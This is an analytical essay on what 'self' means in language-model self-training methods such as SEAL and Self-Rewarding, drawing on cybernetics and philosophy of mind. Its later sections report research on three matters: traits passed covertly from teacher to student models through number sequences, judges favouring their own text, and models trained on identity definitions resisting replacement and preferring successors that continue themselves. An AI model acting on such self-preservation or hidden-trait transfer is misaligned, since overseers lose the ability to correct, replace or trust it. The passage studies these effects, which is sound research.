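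Suppose a passage says that the Tolley Clock Museum opened in 1931 in a disused brewery, and that its founder, the watchmaker Ida Tolley, left it 400 clocks on condition that admission stayed free. (The museum is invented.) A script prompts the model to list the implications of this passage, and the model writes five different lists. One might include "The museum's building was once used to make beer" and "Visitors to the Tolley Clock Museum don't need a ticket". Another might say only that the museum is about clocks and that Ida Tolley cared about them.

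For each list, the script fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the lines of the list. It trains only a small adapter, which takes much less computing than changing all 7 billion parameters. The copy then answers the questions from memory, such as "What was the museum's building used for before 1931?" Results vary from run to run, so the script does this three times per list and averages the scores. If the first list averages four right answers out of five and no other list does better, the script chooses the first list.

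The outer loop discards all fifteen copies and fine-tunes the model they were made from. It trains that model on this passage and 49 others, to produce each passage's winning list when shown the passage. The model should learn how to write such lists for passages it hasn't seen.

Dropping the losing lists amounts to giving them a reward of zero, as in STaR. But whether an answer in STaR is correct doesn't depend on the model that gave it, while the usefulness of a self-edit depends on the model that trains on it. A list about the museum doesn't help a model that already knows those facts. The exact gradient of the expected reward would include a second term for this effect, but the researchers leave it out because they can't differentiate through a round of fine-tuning and testing. The current model also has to write and test new edits in every round, because scores from an earlier checkpoint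 may no longer apply. The researchers also tried two more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms and found them unstable.

Testing self-edits this way is slow. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves fine-tuning the model and then asking it questions, whereas a reward model scores a response in one step. One round required 750 tests and took about six hours on two H100 GPUs.

### Learning facts from text

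After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, checked each answer against the reference answer. GPT-4.1 also wrote its own lists of implications for comparison. In one version of the test, a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B learned each passage separately. In the other, a single copy learned all 200 together. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

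| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's lists, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's lists, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL's lists worked better than GPT-4.1's. For single passages, the lead is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which is too small to mean much. For the 200 passages together, it is a clearer 4.4 points. But the outer loop had trained Qwen on the lists it learned most from, while GPT-4.1 had no such feedback. The comparison therefore shows that practice with a particular learner can make up for being a weaker model, not that a model learns best from its own writing.

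The wording of the request mattered at least as much as the training. The researchers tried five requests, again with one passage at a time:

| Request to the model | Before the outer loop | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
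| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the request raised accuracy by 9.6 points without any training, more than the 7.3 points that two rounds of SEAL added to the plain request. Some of what the outer loop taught the model may simply have been to write more, since the self-edits became much longer in the example that the researchers show. Length can't be the whole explanation, because training helped with every request, including those that already asked for long lists. The gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points. (The researchers put them at roughly 6 to 11, which leaves out the request for a long list.)

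To test what happens when edits accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a series of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on them gradually declined but never collapsed completely. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. SEAL's reward covered only questions about the current passage, so the outer loop didn't reward edits for preserving earlier knowledge. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for getting worse on earlier tasks.

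### Choosing the settings

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved none of the test puzzles when it received only the examples. An earlier method had helped models by briefly fine-tuning them on each puzzle's examples and on variations, such as rotated or mirrored grids. SEAL lets the model choose the settings for this fine-tuning, which people had chosen in the earlier method.

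Here the self-edit consists of seven settings, which the model chooses. Four are yes-or-no choices about which kinds of training example to include. The fifth determines whether the loss covers all the tokens or only the output. The last two are the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

The model filled in 15 forms for each of 11 training puzzles. A script trained a copy of the model according to each form and kept the form if that copy solved the puzzle. The script rejected any form that needed more than 375 training steps, to encourage efficient choices.

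The model filled in five forms for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 forms (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before the outer loop. The settings that people had worked out succeeded every time, because the researchers had kept only puzzles that the best settings could solve. The 72.5% therefore measures how close the model came to a human recipe on puzzles known to suit that recipe. The recipe was the same for every puzzle, and the researchers justify their small training set by noting that the model only has to learn a fixed self-edit. The model may have learned one good way to fill in the form without learning to adjust it to the puzzle.

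Even so, SEAL gives the model a small amount of control over the procedure, which people and their scripts controlled in the earlier methods. On the form, for example, the model chose the learning rate, which engineers normally set. But people designed the form and wrote the functions behind each option, and the model couldn't add an eighth entry. In the fact-learning experiment, the researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes themselves. In both experiments, they also decided what earned a reward and wrote the outer loop, which stayed the same throughout.

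The score also depends on people. Zweiger and colleagues argue that methods based on majority votes or a model's own scores are limited by the model's current ability to evaluate answers. They prefer to test self-edits against outside data, so SEAL does not fit the no-human-labels sense of "self". They acknowledge that their outer loop can't use text that comes without questions, and suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is still in its prompt. That would save human work, but errors in the model's questions and answers would then affect the reward.

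### Ashby on machines that change themselves

Zweiger and colleagues write that SEAL uses the model's output to "parameterize and control its own adaptation process". Cyberneticists, who studied control and feedback in machines and living things, argued over similar claims about "self-organizing" systems in the mid-twentieth century. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can change its own organization.

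The online notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* reconstructs his argument about self-organization. Ashby defines a system's organization as the rule that takes its present state to its next state. A self-organizing system would at least have to change this rule. A heater that runs when the room is below 20 degrees and stops when it is warmer follows a single rule, even though it appears to switch from one way of behaving to another at 20 degrees. If someone turns the dial to 18, the rule does change, but the heater didn't change it. If we count the person as part of the system, then one larger rule covers when she turns the dial, and that rule stays the same.

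Another web page, *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's conclusion that no machine can organize itself in the sense of changing "from a bad way of behaving to a good". A machine S can appear to do so only when it is coupled to a second machine, x. S can then be called self-organizing, but only as a part of the whole, S+x.

Fifteen years earlier, Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, had sounded more favourable to the idea. He noted that many people denied that a determinate machine could spontaneously reorganize itself, yet the nervous system seems to be both determinate and able to do so. The two papers may be compatible. According to the notebook page, the earlier one uses the same definition of organization and shows how a system's organization can *apparently* change when some of its variables move in sudden steps.

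Ashby had also designed a machine of this kind, the homeostat. If changed conditions push its essential variables out of their safe range, an upper level randomly resets the lower level's connections. The machine survives if the new connections bring the variables back into range. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper, stresses that anything new in the homeostat's behaviour comes from this random resetting, and that the lower level has no built-in tendency to change.

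SEAL has the same two-part structure. A self-edit doesn't alter the model's parameters until the fine-tuning script, which is Ashby's x, applies it. SEAL goes further than the homeostat in one respect, because the model proposes the changes, and the outer loop improves its proposals, whereas the homeostat's changes are random resets.

### Von Foerster on the environment

Heinz von Foerster reached a similar conclusion from physics in *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments* (2003), a reprint of a talk he gave to a 1959 conference on self-organizing systems. He opened the talk by declaring that self-organizing systems do not exist.

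Von Foerster's argument concerns entropy, a measure of disorder that can't fall in a sealed region, by the second law of thermodynamics. In a sealed universe containing only a self-organizing system and its environment, the system's entropy might fall by 5 units as it organizes itself. The environment's entropy must then rise by at least 5. If some of the processes are irreversible, it rises by more, perhaps 8, leaving the universe 3 units more disordered. Von Foerster concludes that the system's activity was disorganizing.

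One could object that the system shouldn't be held responsible for the whole universe, so von Foerster moves the seal inwards until it encloses only the system. The second law then applies to the system alone, so its entropy can't fall, and it rises if any process inside is irreversible. Perhaps one region inside the system did become more ordered, and that region is the true self-organizing system. But sealing off that region leads to the same result, and so on with smaller and smaller regions until nothing is left.

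He still uses the term for a system that takes energy and order from its surroundings. In the first step of his argument, the system becomes more ordered at the expense of its environment, while the two together become more disordered. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* therefore isn't quite right to credit him with showing that only organisms and their environments taken together organize themselves.

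The physics doesn't carry over directly to SEAL, because question-answering accuracy isn't a kind of entropy, but the dependence on surroundings does. Von Foerster's best illustration of that dependence is a box of cubes with magnets glued to their faces. When someone shakes the box, the cubes join into an elaborate structure. The shaking has no direction, but the magnets hold some of the arrangements it produces and not others. In SEAL, the model's varied attempts at a list resemble the shaking, and the reference answers resemble the magnets. The comparison understates the model's contribution, since its attempts are intelligible text from the start and improve between rounds.

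### Drawing the boundary around the loop

An obvious reply to Ashby is to widen the system's boundary. If the system includes the model, the fine-tuning script, the outer loop and the questions, nothing outside it changes the parameters. This reply is legitimate. Von Foerster observes that some systems don't "come wrapped in a skin", and that "it is up to us" to define their boundaries.

By Ashby's definition, however, this larger system's organization doesn't change. Its parameters are now part of its state, and its rule is to write edits, test them and train on the best, which stayed the same from the first round to the last. Letting the model choose the learning rate makes no difference. Write θ for the model's current parameters and F(θ, a) for the parameters that result from training with the learning rate a. If the model's choice depends on its parameters, a becomes a(θ), and the next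 parameters are

G(θ) = F( θ, a(θ) )

G is still a single fixed rule, even if the learning rate varies between rounds or some choices are random. With the small boundary, the model's organization changes, but something other than the model changes it. The system within the large boundary depends on nothing outside, but its organization stays the same.

But Ashby's argument applies equally to a person who teaches herself Greek, if her brain follows fixed laws, and most people would still say she taught herself. The notebook page questions whether Ashby's definition is what people generally mean by self-organization. Gershenson and Heylighen's *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* shows that the same system can appear self-organizing or self-disorganizing depending on the level at which an observer describes it, and also takes the observer's purpose into account.

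For most purposes, the difference between the student and the model is where the processes that change them are located. When the student studies, processes in her own brain alter her memory, and people agree on what counts as part of her before they ask what she did. Qwen's parameters are altered by a script, which could just as well train another model on someone else's text.

The word "self-adapting" is therefore accurate if "self" refers to the whole loop, but it then describes a system rather than the model alone. The name "self-cleaning oven" is accurate because the heating element and the timer are parts of the oven. It would be odd to say that the enamel cleans itself, even though the enamel is what gets clean. Similarly, "the system adapted itself" can be true if the system includes the model, the scripts, the human-written questions and GPT-4.1 as examiner, but "the model adapted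 itself" credits the model with work done by the whole system.

The name fits better once the outer loop has finished, because a fairly small system, the model with its fine-tuning script, can then adapt to new text without a score. It needs only the passage and the request. The test questions measure the result but don't affect it. The reference answers, though, had already influenced how the model writes its lists.

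Wherever the boundary goes, the model wrote most of the training text and got better at writing it. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the edits instead, with a reward based on how much the student improves, and the two loops would work as before.

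## Which model counts as the "self", and whether it matters

The data-source sense of "self" requires the training text to come from the model being trained, so it would no longer fit SEAL if a separate teacher wrote the self-edits. Training changes a model's parameters, however, so the model that wrote the data and the model that learns from them are rarely identical. This complicates the data-source sense, which sounds like the simplest of the four. Methods with "self" in their names differ in what the writing model and the learning model have in common.

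### Four ways to be the same model

The strictest version of the data-source sense requires the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to have the same parameters. Self-Instruct meets this requirement only at the start of training, because GPT-3 wrote all the exercises before its fine-tuning began and the first training step changes its parameters. A method can continue to meet it only if the model keeps writing new data as it changes. Reinforcement learning does roughly this, and researchers call such data "on-policy". For the responses, ordinary RLHF therefore meets the requirement better than most methods with the "self-" prefix.

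From the second round of STaR on, a fine-tuned GPT-J generates the rationales, and a fresh copy of the original GPT-J is trained on them. Both models start from the same checkpoint, but neither is fine-tuned from the other.

From SPIN's second round on, the model trained partly on answers from an older checkpoint, because the researchers kept the previous round's pairs in the training data. Those answers are the model's own only if the whole series of checkpoints counts as one model.

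In SELF-ALIGN, LLaMA writes the answers and is then fine-tuned on them, starting from the same parameters. Its prompt includes the principles only when it writes the answers. Without that difference in prompts, it would learn little from the fine-tuning.

These distinctions would hardly matter if a model learned or judged in the same way whoever had written the text.

### A preference for cats, passed on in numbers

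Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is prompted that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and a script discards any continuation that contains anything else. The researchers fine-tune a "student", here a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student can then name cats far more often than before.

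SELF-ALIGN has nearly the same design. The behavior it is meant to teach is visible in the answers, but the number experiments suggest that a prompt could also affect the data in ways nobody would notice by reading it.

According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student have the parameters θ and the teacher θ + d, where d is a small change that made the teacher prefer cats. For some prompt about numbers, let J record how much the output changes with each parameter. The two models' outputs then differ by about J·d. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step moves the student's parameters by a small multiple of

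s = Jᵀ(J·d)

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = |J·d|²

which is never negative. For example, with two parameters, J = (1, 2) and d = (0.1, 0.3), the outputs differ by 0.7, the step points along (0.7, 1.4), and the overlap is 0.49. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even though the prompt was about numbers. A student with unrelated parameters has a different J, and adding d to its parameters wouldn't make it prefer cats, so the argument doesn't apply. It also implies that a teacher identical to the student has nothing to pass on, because d is then zero. A prompt is not a change of parameters, so the argument covers a prompted teacher only as far as the prompt acts like one.

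Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which include versions trained from different random starting parameters or on different data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then compared students trained on those teachers' numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the percentage of students whose preference exceeded every control's, and the median rise in preference among those students, in percentage points. For Pythia, "different data" means the same texts in a different order.

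| Teacher and student share | Pythia: above all controls | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: above all controls | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97 | 35.3 | 86 | 9.6 |
| Random start, different data | 47 | 6.0 | 37 | 2.1 |
| Data, different random start | 16 | 1.9 | 48 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 | 37 | 2.5 |

Transfer was far stronger when both models started from the same checkpoint, but some occurred in every condition, including between Pythia and OLMo. In OLMo, sharing only the random initial parameters gave no advantage. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so transfer between them may be weaker in practice.

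Transfer wasn't always strongest when the teacher and student had exactly the same parameters, either. Teachers made from a checkpoint 85,000 steps into Pythia's training influenced later checkpoints more than that checkpoint itself. Tang and colleagues found that some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, and others the reverse. Within one training run, they explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer by multiplying a teacher factor by a student factor and correcting for how close the checkpoints were.

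This complicates comparisons between unrelated models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two models on the same million number sequences, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote while prompted to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few percent. The experiment used one random seed per setting. The Qwen student may have named cats more often because the data also came from a Qwen model, or Llama may learn poorly from number sequences, since Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 in their own tests.

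Simple number frequencies can also carry some of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number began the teacher's continuations. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

Students no longer benefited from being the same model as the teacher when they learned from its full next-token probabilities instead of from text it had written. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, which any student can learn from. When the researchers used only the teacher's likeliest tokens and removed animal names from the loss, almost no transfer remained from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some remained between copies of the same model. The remaining transfer is a better candidate for an effect of sameness than the original transfer, although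 other animal-related words may have carried part of it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to produce a trait. A vector taken from one model made that model's own trait-influenced text easier to predict, but helped less reliably with another model's text. Part of the vector apparently has meaning only inside the model it came from.

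Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia with all parameters trained. Nief and colleagues also found that it depended on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's standard prompt. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so parameters alone don't determine how a model will behave.

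### Judges and their own text

A model that scores responses may favour its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each choose between two summaries of a news article, its own and one by another model or a person. If two models agreed about quality, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 100%, but the total was higher for every pair. GPT-4 also identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

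Panickssery and colleagues use "self" to mean the same underlying model under different prompts, and they do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. They suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and trained other copies on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels. Across all these models, the better a model was at recognizing its summaries, the more it preferred them. When the fine-tuned models acted as judges, their "own" summaries came from the checkpoint before fine-tuning.

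The researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary wrongly labelled as its own. The swap had no clear effect on the other collection or on Llama 2, which was an unreliable judge and changed its choice 89% of the time when the order of the two summaries was reversed.

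Newer tests differ on how much of the preference is real. A judge might score its own text highly because the text is better, or because the judge scores all text highly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) controlled for both and found that self-preference was no longer significant, but that authorship labels still affected scores. In one comparison, judges gave their own text an average of 5.16 when it was correctly labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labelled as another model's.

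*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality differently, by comparing a judge's ranking of an answer with the rankings outside judges gave it. All eight models it tested on medical questions ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and they favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although recognition should have increased it. If a judge favours its family's answers as much as its own, identical parameters can't be the cause, and shared preferences from similar training are a more likely one.

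One form of similarity is predictability, measured by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually appear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' scores for their own and other models' outputs at similar perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. For programming outputs that the judge identified as its own, the ratio was 1.88. Predictability therefore can't explain all of the preference in programming, where recognition remains a possible cause.

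In Self-Rewarding Language Models, M1 writes all four of the responses it ranks, so a preference for its own text over text from other sources would have little effect. A preference for familiar text could still distort the ranking, since some of M1's answers are more typical of it than others. The risk is greater in Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the current model scores answers from several checkpoints, including its own.

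### Forgetting less from one's own text

The Self-Instruct experiments did not settle whether a model benefits more from training on its own text than on other text of equal quality. Later experiments suggest that a model trained on its own text forgets less of what it could already do.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how much performance they lost on other tasks. In one condition, the models learned from correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. In another, they learned from their own current attempts through reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

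| Task | Gain from the larger model's answers | Loss on other tasks | Gain from reinforcement learning | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the source of the answers, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on correct answers from their own starting checkpoint. This caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. But when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, ordinary fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. To limit forgetting, then, the model that generates the answers has to stay close to the model being trained throughout training. Chen, Razin and colleagues count STaR as approximately on-policy,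 but the two models match less closely in STaR than in their own experiment, because STaR restarts training from the original model in each round.

Most of reinforcement learning's other features did not matter for forgetting. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most tests, and models trained with a simpler algorithm also forgot little, though they learned less. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that models forgot less when they learned only from their own correct answers than when they learned from outside examples of both good and bad answers, so learning what to avoid does not explain the protection. Methods that train on the model's own answers also changed its output probabilities less for the same performance.

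*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern when the teacher and student share parameters but have different prompts. Its "self-teacher" is the model with feedback on earlier attempts added to its prompt. The paper reports that fine-tuning the student on successful answers from the initial self-teacher led to worse results on the programming task and more forgetting than having the student keep generating its own attempts during training.

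Training on the model's own text might help because the model wrote it or because the text is predictable to the model. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations. They fine-tuned models on human-written solutions, on the model's own correct solutions, or on the human solutions with the surprising tokens left out of the loss. A token counted as surprising if the model gave it a probability below 40% (a perplexity above 2.5). The table shows the average change in scores on other tasks, as a percentage of the original scores.

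| Training data | Gemma 2 2B, programming | Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, programming | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | −38.2 | −36.7 | −34.7 | −14.1 |
| The model's own solutions | −8.1 | −1.7 | +3.1 | +0.3 |
| Human solutions without surprising tokens | +0.4 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Training on human-written text with the surprising tokens left out protected the models from forgetting about as well as training on their own solutions. When the researchers trained Llama on solutions from several other models, more predictable solutions also tended to cause less forgetting. The protection therefore seems to come from the text's similarity to what the model would have written, which is very high for the model's own text. Predictability doesn't explain all of the protection, though. Leaving out a random quarter of the tokens reduced Gemma's loss on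 the programming data from 38.2% to 8.6%, but unlike leaving out the surprising tokens, it made the model worse at programming.

Wu and colleagues found that solutions from the starting checkpoint protected well against forgetting, while Chen, Razin and colleagues found such data inadequate. The two groups used different tasks and training settings, and both found that smaller training steps reduce forgetting, so the results may not conflict. If human solutions already exist, protecting against forgetting can take less computing than it does with the model's own text. For Gemma's programming data, finding the surprising tokens took five minutes, while generating and filtering the model's own text took 12 hours of graphics-processor time.

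Training a generative model on its own output often degrades it, according to *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), which argues that this is inevitable. The claim is nearly true by definition, because the paper counts any change in the model's predictions during such training as forgetting. By that standard, a model that learned to solve more problems from its own correct answers would also have forgotten something. The experiments on forgetting kept only correct answers or rewarded them, so the training added information that the model's raw output lacks.

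### What "I" refers to

Researchers decide which checkpoints count as one model, but they can also ask a model what it considers itself to be. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) surveys the possible answers. According to *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), these include a running instance, the weights (the model's parameters), a persona, the model together with its tools, a lineage of models and a collective. Douglas and colleagues argue that the choice among them can change a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals does.

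Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models to use "I" for one of five things: their weights, a running instance, the model family, their goal or their preferences. For each, they also defined what counts as the same individual and when that individual ends.

Whether a training method involves a single self depends on which of these definitions applies. If a model is its weights, then changing them produces a different individual, so no model can be the product of its own training. If it is a running instance, the M1 that scores a response in a new conversation is not the M1 that wrote it. The family definition is the broadest, since it would make all of SPIN's checkpoints one self, and arguably the several models in Constitutional AI too.

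For each definition, Hao and Ho prepared 1,200 short exchanges about identity that contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. The five models were gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it. Hao and Ho then told each model about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was the same individual. They also asked each model to approve being shut down and having its work given either to that deployment or to an unrelated one. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

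| "I" refers to | Identical deployment "is me" | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added definition | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 |

The weights version's answer in the first column mostly shows that the model learned its definition, because training had taught it that anything with the same parameters is "you". The family figure is low partly because many answers called the two deployments members of one lineage but not the same individual.

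Although the training never mentioned approving or resisting anything, a separate test about replacement found that models also became more likely to reject changes that would end whatever they had learned to call "I". The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for the goal version to 52 for the instance version. The models generally didn't become more protective of other things, so the training hadn't simply made them resist change.

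Hao and Ho also asked for approval to copy the model when the copy would not help with the task. Average approval rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% under the four definitions that allow several copies of one self. Approval rose in four of the models, but in Gemma it fell from 69% to 12% or less.

One scenario resembles the methods in which a checkpoint helps produce its successor. The model had to choose whether to train a successor as its own continuation, as a separate individual that puts the old model's instructions first, or as one that follows the operator. Before the added training, the models chose the successor that follows the operator in 96% of answers. After training with the family, goal and preference definitions, they chose their own continuation in 43–48%. In SPIN and Self-Rewarding Language Models, the checkpoint makes no such choice, because the researchers' script decides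 how its output trains the next one.

All of these results come from forced choices in invented situations, and none of the models could act on its answer. Hao and Ho trained each version with a single random seed and had another language model classify the responses. Some starting figures are also unreliable, since the original gpt-oss reached a decision in only 31% of its answers about replacement. Hao and Ho don't claim that the models are conscious or have selves beyond the self-descriptions they produce. The models' answers also couldn't settle which checkpoint a name like "Self-Rewarding" refers to, because 150 training steps were enough to reverse the same model's answer.

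## Whether any of these methods involves agency

In the agency sense of "self", a model directs its own training by standards it holds as its own. A model's answers about itself can't show whether it does this, because training can change those answers. What the model does in each method is better evidence. None of the methods fully fits the description, but some may fit part of it.

### Verdicts that change the judge

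People form their characters partly by judging what they do. A woman who winces at her own sarcasm may be kinder next time, and then wince at slightly different things. The training in Self-Rewarding Language Models has the same structure. One model, M1, scores its own answers, and those scores are used to train the next model, M2, which then scores the next batch. The change in behaviour is large. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred M2's answer in 55.5% of comparisons and M1's in 11.7%. A system whose evaluations shape its later dispositions does part of what people do when they form their characters, whether or not it is conscious.

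The paper's language suggests more than that. Yuan and colleagues want to develop "an agent that possesses all the abilities desired during training", describe the model's skills as a means to "iteratively train itself", and have it "self-modify its own training set". In reinforcement learning, "agent" ordinarily means any program that takes actions and receives rewards. The researchers are the ones who desired the abilities, but someone who reads all three phrases in their everyday senses will imagine a model deciding what to become.

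The woman who winces could differ from M1 in two ways. She knows the sarcasm was hers, and she disapproves of it by a standard she accepts.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, until Perry realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and the belief was true of him. But he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

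No description can replace "I" in that explanation. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In another version, Perry sees his own reflection in mirrors at the ends of the aisle and takes it for another man. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess", then pushes his cart faster to catch him.

Perry credits many of these points to the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) retells Castañeda's story of a soldier who fights heroically in a battle and then loses his memory to an injury. The soldier could read a history of the battle and admire its hero without knowing that he was reading about himself.

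Perry's solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Other shoppers can share the belief that Perry is the one spilling sugar. They can also share the state that people express by saying "I am making a mess", which leads well-meaning shoppers to check their own carts. But a shopper in that state has a belief about himself, so it amounts to a belief about Perry only when the shopper is Perry.

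M1 is in much the same position as Perry at the mirror. The judging prompt contains a question, a response and the rubric, but nothing that identifies who wrote the response. The instruction to "assess from the AI Assistant perspective" gives M1 a point of view without naming an author. When M1 gives its own answer two points out of five, it hasn't thereby judged that it gave poor advice. If another model had written the same words, the prompt and M1's scores would have been the same, apart from random variation in the scores.

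M1's scores nevertheless change its own parameters, whereas Perry's belief about the man in the mirror didn't lead him to fix his own torn sack. M1 doesn't have to recognize the answers as its own, because the training script applies the scores to the model that wrote the answers. Similarly, if an attendant mended the sack of whichever shopper Perry complained about, Perry's sack would be mended even if he didn't realize he was that shopper.

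Philosophers disagree about how far action depends on thoughts of this kind. Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) denies that, to act, people generally need to take account of the relation between a word like "I" and what it stands for. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he meant in 1979.

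A robot vacuum cleaner may illustrate how this dispute applies to models. A robot with a torn bag might circle a table, following the dust it has just dropped. The manufacturer can solve the problem with a sensor that stops the motor when the bag leaks. The robot doesn't need a thought about itself, because the sensor is in the same machine as the motor it stops. On a functional reading, which defines a mental state by what it does, Perry's "I" works similarly by letting information about a shopper guide that same shopper's hands.

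The Self-Rewarding loop as a whole has such a connection, but M1 alone does not, because its scoring doesn't depend on whose text it is. Models that recognize their own text tend to favour it, whereas Perry fixed his mistake when he recognized it as his own.

Constitutional AI comes closer to involving agency, because the model reads the request for a critique directly after its own reply, in the same conversation. The reply's position marks it as the assistant's. A script could put another model's reply there and the critique would still go ahead, but people also mistake other people's actions for their own, as when a driver apologizes for a dent that someone else made.

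One can therefore act on oneself without knowing it. A developer could easily supply a functional substitute for that knowledge by adding "you wrote this response" to the judging prompt. That might change the scores, but M1 would still be applying someone else's rubric.

### Wanting, deciding and planning

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Bratman each give an influential account of how people govern themselves. Each account includes a condition that can be stated in functional terms and compared with Self-Rewarding, where the model judges responses, and with SEAL, where it writes its own training material or chooses its training settings.

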